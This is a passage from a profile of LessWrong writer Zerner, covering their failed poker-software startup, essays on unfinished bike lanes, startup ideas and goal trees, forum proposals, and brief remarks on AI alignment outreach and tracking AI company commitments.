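Zerner traced part of the problem to Y Combinator's advice, which they had understood as "build it and they will come", meaning that success follows if you make something people want. A reader, again probably Shapira, agreed that most startups fail because they don't make something people want, but said that trouble getting customers is probably the second most common cause. He pointed Zerner to an essay in which Paul Graham writes that a startup idea should include both a product and a way to get its first customers. Graham also describes the "Collison installation", named after the founders of the payments company Stripe, who would set up their software on a willing person's laptop on the spot. Zerner had read most of Graham's essays but didn't recall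 much about finding customers, and concluded that they had misunderstood the message.

Galfond's poker training business shared this misunderstanding. In *down to business poker training part 2*, he recalls that his team undervalued marketing and wrongly assumed that having the best product would be enough. The site still succeeded, perhaps partly because Galfond was already a well-known player. Weak marketing also hurt Premium Poker Tools, but so few people were willing to pay that better marketing would probably have produced only a slightly larger small business.

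### Sunk costs or the planning fallacy?

One reader, who had quit a first startup after six months without enough traction, thought Zerner's story belonged beside every definition of the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of unrecoverable time or money already spent on it. Zerner disagreed and blamed the planning fallacy. They said they had kept going because they really expected the next two months of work to produce good results.

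One way to tell bad forecasts from sunk costs is to imagine giving the half-finished program to a stranger who shares Zerner's forecasts but has spent nothing on it. If the stranger would also continue, the forecasts are the problem. If the stranger would stop, sunk costs are probably affecting Zerner's decision to continue.

Zerner's explanation fits the first year well. They were already saying "another month or two" when they had spent only a couple of months on the program and had little to lose by stopping. A stranger who believed a month's work would produce a serious rival to Flopzilla might well have done it.

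The second year is less clear. Zerner thought then that they might not choose the project again if they could go back, but that it was worth another six months because they had the code and were close to finishing. That reasoning isn't necessarily a fallacy, since existing code leaves less work to do. But Zerner also recalls feeling pressure to make the time already spent worthwhile, which is what the reader meant by sunk costs.

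Neither explanation covers the mistake about demand. Zerner could have finished every feature on schedule and still found almost nobody willing to pay.

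## What has Zerner written on LessWrong?

Zerner has written on LessWrong since at least February 2014, when they posted a short piece on how people who want to do good can gain more from risky careers. *Startups*, LessWrong's index of posts about new companies, lists 15 posts by Zerner between then and April 2024, including four about Premium Poker Tools. The 15 posts have a median score of 21 points from reader votes, and the highest score is 57, for the first poker post. The most popular post in the index has 645 points, so Zerner's startup writing has had a modest audience.

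Zerner's most successful essay, *Losing the root for the tree* (2022), is on a broader subject. LessWrong's moderators "curated" it, and it placed 24th in the forum's vote on the best posts of 2022 (*Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 2024).

Zerner has also posted more than 100 quick takes. They once noticed that they were writing many more of these and far fewer full posts, and wondered whether the feature was good for them. Without it, they thought, they might have turned an idea into a better post, or might have written nothing.

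In one quick take, Zerner thought that most authors, including themselves, would help readers more by spending a long time on a few posts. In another, they said that most of their posts don't seem useful to anyone, but that they may as well publish freely because they can't tell in advance which ones will be useful. Zerner could do both by trying out ideas in quick takes and developing the ones that readers responded to. They have made a similar comparison with stand-up comedy, where comedians test jokes at open mics and save the good ones for performances.

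### Unfinished bridges

Zerner's *Beware unfinished bridges* (2024) is about projects that are worth nothing until they are complete. The main example is a protected bike lane along Naito Parkway in Portland, Oregon. A common typology divides people into four groups by the least separation from traffic they will accept when cycling: none, an unprotected bike lane, a protected lane, or a path away from traffic. Zerner says most people need a protected lane.

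Suppose one of these people wants to ride from point A to point G, a trip with six links, but refuses to leave protected lanes. Protecting five links is as useless to them as protecting none, so the sixth supplies all the value. Zerner concludes that building a lane from A to B and then stopping is like building part of a bridge, and that a city should start only if it has a plan to finish.

Jackson Wagner, a reader, replied that this is true of one rider but not of a city. People start and end their trips in different places, and some trips lie entirely on Naito Parkway. Many cautious riders would also walk their bikes along the sidewalk for a block to get from one good lane to another. Added up over thousands of people, each new lane would bring a small benefit, with no threshold. Wagner compared this to Spotify, where a new song is worthless to most listeners but still makes the service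 slightly better.

A simple calculation suggests that Zerner and Wagner are both partly right. Suppose every trip has six links and the city has protected a random half of all links. The chance that a given trip is fully protected is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 percent. It rises to 26 percent when 80 percent of links are protected, and to 53 percent when 90 percent are. Adding up many riders turns the sudden jump into a smooth curve, but the curve is nearly flat at first. Trip length matters a lot, though. If trips have only two links, protecting half the links fully protects a quarter of trips.

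Another reader, Tiuto, wrote a simulation of the same problem. The program gives every square on a grid a random destination, adds paths, and counts how many squares can reach their destinations. The first few paths connect almost no squares to their destinations, but each additional path then connects many. Straight paths worked better than wandering ones. On a 100-by-100 grid, a random destination is about 67 squares away on average, while people in real cities make many short trips, so the simulation probably exaggerates how much a city has to build before anyone benefits.

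Tiuto's results form an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Zerner had learned about S-curves after writing the essay, wished they had known about them earlier, and now thinks S-curves are the right way to model these situations. This changes the advice somewhat, because a city with many disconnected lanes may be just below the steep part of the curve, where one more link is worth the most, even if the city never completes the network. A city that already has good lanes almost everywhere gains little from finishing the last few.

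Other readers defended partial networks. One said that people also use bike lanes for recreation, and that a city should trust measurements of lane use over Zerner's analysis. Another estimated that 13 percent of people would ride in unprotected lanes, and added that nobody will take up cycling if there are no lanes.

Zerner extended the argument to charity, where many small groups make slight progress on many different goals. Zerner admitted that this progress is worth something, but thought it small enough to round down to zero. That is hard to justify in general, because a charity that hands out mosquito nets protects another household with each net, whether or not it reaches the whole country. The argument works better for goals such as changing a law, where a campaign that falls just short may achieve very little.

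### How to start a company

Zerner had used a similar bike lane example a year earlier, in a footnote to *Startups are like firewood* (2023), which compares founding a company to lighting a fire. A spark can light tinder but not a log, so the person making the fire has to work up through twigs and small pieces of wood.

Zerner's log was a website with product recommendations so trustworthy that companies would have much less reason to advertise. Zerner estimated worldwide advertising spending at about $800 billion. The tinder was a guide to the best pad thai in one part of Portland. Cooking school graduates would write three reviews of each of 20 restaurants, at $30 per review for the meal and a small payment, for a total of $1,800. If people recommended the guide to friends, Zerner would expand to other dishes, other cities and eventually other products. Zerner thinks a startup idea is a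 hypothesis about how the fire will start, so a founder who can describe only the log doesn't have an idea yet.

Burning twigs heat the next piece of wood, but a popular pad thai guide in Portland would do little to attract readers in Denver, so each city might need its own tinder. When a reader suggested that the fire stands for creating value, Zerner said they had been thinking more about profit, but they don't explain who would pay for the pad thai guide. Zerner expected companies to eventually pay a lot to avoid being left off the full site, which would give readers a reason to stop trusting it.

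Later that month, Zerner published a much longer review of advice on finding startup ideas, from both investors and founders of small independent companies. Zerner noticed that much of the advice rests on an unstated assumption that the founder wants to become a billionaire. An investor who backs 30 companies can still do very well if 29 fail and the other becomes enormous. Investors therefore care a lot about market size, while someone who just wants to quit their job can succeed in a small market. Zerner planned to earn enough to retire first, then try to make billions.

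Zerner's favorite advice in the review was that an idea has to meet every requirement, just as a car needs all four wheels to run. A reader who summarized the review in a paragraph added a warning that people have been searching for good technology startups for decades, so advice that all the experts agree on may no longer lead to good ideas.

Zerner was still looking for an idea in April 2024, and cold emails and calls to small businesses had led to only a few meetings. *The Mom Test* (2024) summarizes Rob Fitzpatrick's book of the same name, about how to interview potential customers. Fitzpatrick says almost anyone, not just a founder's mother, will be too polite to criticize an idea if the founder asks what they think of it. So he tells founders to ask people about their lives and specific things they have done, and to treat compliments as bad data.

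The book explained an interview that had puzzled Zerner. An employee of a small window installation company had complained about the software it used to send workers to jobs, and said the company would definitely pay for an app designed for small firms. But he hadn't seriously looked for one. Zerner found several that seemed decent and reasonably priced and emailed him about them, but the employee wasn't interested. Fitzpatrick would say that people with a serious problem have usually tried to solve it, so founders should ask what they have tried.

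Zerner was right to hesitate to rely on this too much, since people often don't look for solutions even to problems that really bother them. But in this case Zerner had done the searching for him and he still didn't respond, which is much stronger evidence that the problem was minor than a failure to search would be.

Zerner also decided to end interviews by asking for introductions. If everyone introduces two more people, two interviews lead to four, then eight. The number grows this way only if each interview leads to more than one new interview on average. If the average is 0.8, two initial interviews will lead to about ten in total before the introductions run out.

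A reader objected that the cold calls needed to get the first interviews waste other people's time. Zerner replied that a call is acceptable if they would approve of it without knowing whether they would be the caller or the recipient. Zerner thought some sincere, well-targeted calls would pass this test and thoughtless ones would not.

### Losing sight of the goal

In *Losing the root for the tree*, Zerner tells the story of a product manager at an invented company called Danslist, whose boss wants a web page to load faster. Engineers suggest fetching data from three services at once instead of one after another. They would first have to switch databases and then rewrite the services, which would take months and save 60 to 80 milliseconds. The manager then realizes that removing a few unnecessary code libraries would take about a week and save 1,200 milliseconds.

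Zerner draws the plan as a tree, with the main goal at the root and the tasks that serve it on the branches. The thickness of each line shows how much a task contributes to the one above it. The line from the new database to faster fetching is thick, because the engineers can't do one without the other. But faster fetching does little for the page's speed, and speed does little for the page's success.

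One reader described the thickness of a line as a derivative, meaning how much the higher goal changes when the lower one does. The effect of a task on the root is then the product of the thicknesses of all the lines between them. If the new fetching method delivered 5 percent of the possible gain in speed, and speed accounted for 10 percent of the page's success, the project would contribute at most half a percent of that success.

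The manager then moves up the tree instead of down. They realize that users care more about prices and selection than about the page, start a successful referral program, and eventually become chief executive of another company. They are unhappy there, and quit after asking what the career was for. In the last few lines, a nuclear bomb kills the manager and everyone they care about. Zerner's point is that every other goal depends on being alive, and that the manager had never put being alive on the tree.

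Readers mostly loved *Losing the root for the tree*. One, an AI alignment researcher, thought it might make them far more productive. At least two later posts about alignment research link to it. Another reader asked how the method was better than a reminder to think about the big picture. A third had drawn trees and found them useful, but said the results always felt like common sense and the method might not noticeably help half the people who tried it.

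The main difficulty is knowing how thick to draw the lines. The manager's mistake was never asking how many milliseconds the new fetching method would save, and they couldn't have learned that from a tree full of guesses. But drawing a tree at least prompts the question, which is easy to forget when each step makes sense as a way of completing the one before it.

### Evidence and disagreement

Many of the quick takes are about everyday conversation. In one, Alice asks Bob how he is and he answers "Good." Bob isn't known as a liar, but Zerner treats his answer as only weak evidence that he is well, because most people say "Good," just as they praise a new program, whether or not they mean it.

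Zerner has applied the same thinking to betting, which they would like to do more often because it encourages accurate beliefs. But a stranger who is eager to take the other side probably knows something Zerner doesn't, which should make Zerner less confident and may leave them unwilling to bet. Betting has gone better with friends, when both sides trust each other and simply disagree.

Zerner also dislikes what they call "yes, and" culture, named after the rule in improvised comedy that performers should accept what a partner says and build on it. They think direct disagreement is taboo in most American social circles, so people say something agreeable before gently changing direction. Zerner would prefer more directness, but admitted that they were struggling to find examples they could share and that changing the norm was probably practical only in small groups.

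In another quick take, Zerner describes an "adversarial mindset" that may explain why the norm exists. Someone with this mindset who is told "I think your belief is wrong" hears "You're dumb" and defends their self-esteem instead of examining the belief. If many people react this way, polite softening is useful, at least among strangers. Zerner seems to have some sympathy with this, since they also think hidden insults matter about as much as open ones, although moderators often can't be sure an insult was intended.

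### Proposals for the forum

Zerner has suggested many changes to LessWrong. One was to have more discussion posts, in which an author names a topic, gives a few thoughts, and asks what others think. People already do this with friends and at meetups, and on the forum more people could contribute. Zerner thought the drawback was that readers would have to sort through many low-quality posts to find the ones they wanted.

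Zerner also wanted people to write careful summaries and explanations of the Sequences. Because Yudkowsky had written the essays quickly, Zerner thought that someone who spent four months on a single essay could explain it better. Zerner worried that people would soon stop seeing these new versions unless the original essays linked to them prominently. When a reader said that shorter versions would help the community grow, Zerner agreed but warned that making the ideas easier and more popular could also dilute the community. Zerner has also summarized essays by Paul Graham, and *How to get startup ideas* shortens one of them while keeping Graham's wording.

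Zerner got the idea for a "virtual water cooler" from a podcast about LessOnline, a festival for people who read LessWrong and similar blogs. Ben Pace, one of the organizers, had said that the most valuable part of such events was the conversation between presentations, so LessOnline dropped the presentations. Zerner wanted to provide the same kind of casual conversation online and offered to build a minimum viable product if enough people were interested.

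Another proposal dealt with discussions that die out. Zerner sometimes decides against writing a detailed reply because they expect nobody else to put in much effort. Other people may be doing the same, in which case a discussion they would all have enjoyed never happens. Zerner suggested something like an assurance contract, in which people promise to take part only if enough others promise too.

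### Remarks on AI

Zerner has made only a few short remarks about AI, mostly about explaining or organizing work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They thought Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working well once it becomes a target, could help explain the problem to people in business and politics, who already know how hard it is to make an organization do what they want. They also used Facebook's feed as an example. A company that wants to show people the best posts might promote those with many votes, views and replies, and end up promoting angry arguments, which also get many replies.

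They also had ideas for bringing more people into alignment research. One was a public backlog of useful tasks that don't require exceptional talent, such as studying whether other fields progress faster when they have more researchers. Another was to give grants to anyone who wants to do the research, but only enough to live very frugally, so that the money wouldn't attract people who had no intention of working. Low pay would discourage some of those people, but it wouldn't show which of the remaining applicants could do good research, and it would put off capable people with higher expenses.

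Zerner's interest in the subject seems to come from the concern about existential risk that they described on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the account adamzerner has made only six comments. Zerner asked someone there who had also come to prioritize existential risk how long it had taken them to change their mind and how thinking about the risk affected them emotionally.

After seeing the title of a post that accused Anthropic of quietly retreating from its safety commitments, Zerner proposed a watchdog that would track such promises and publish a "wall of shame". Zerner hoped this would deter AI companies from breaking their word. Someone already tracking the commitments replied that it might also discourage companies from making any. A company that makes several real commitments and breaks some is usually better than one that makes none, but only the first would appear on the wall.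 The commenter was still open to a more careful version and offered to advise, or perhaps hire, someone who wanted to run one.
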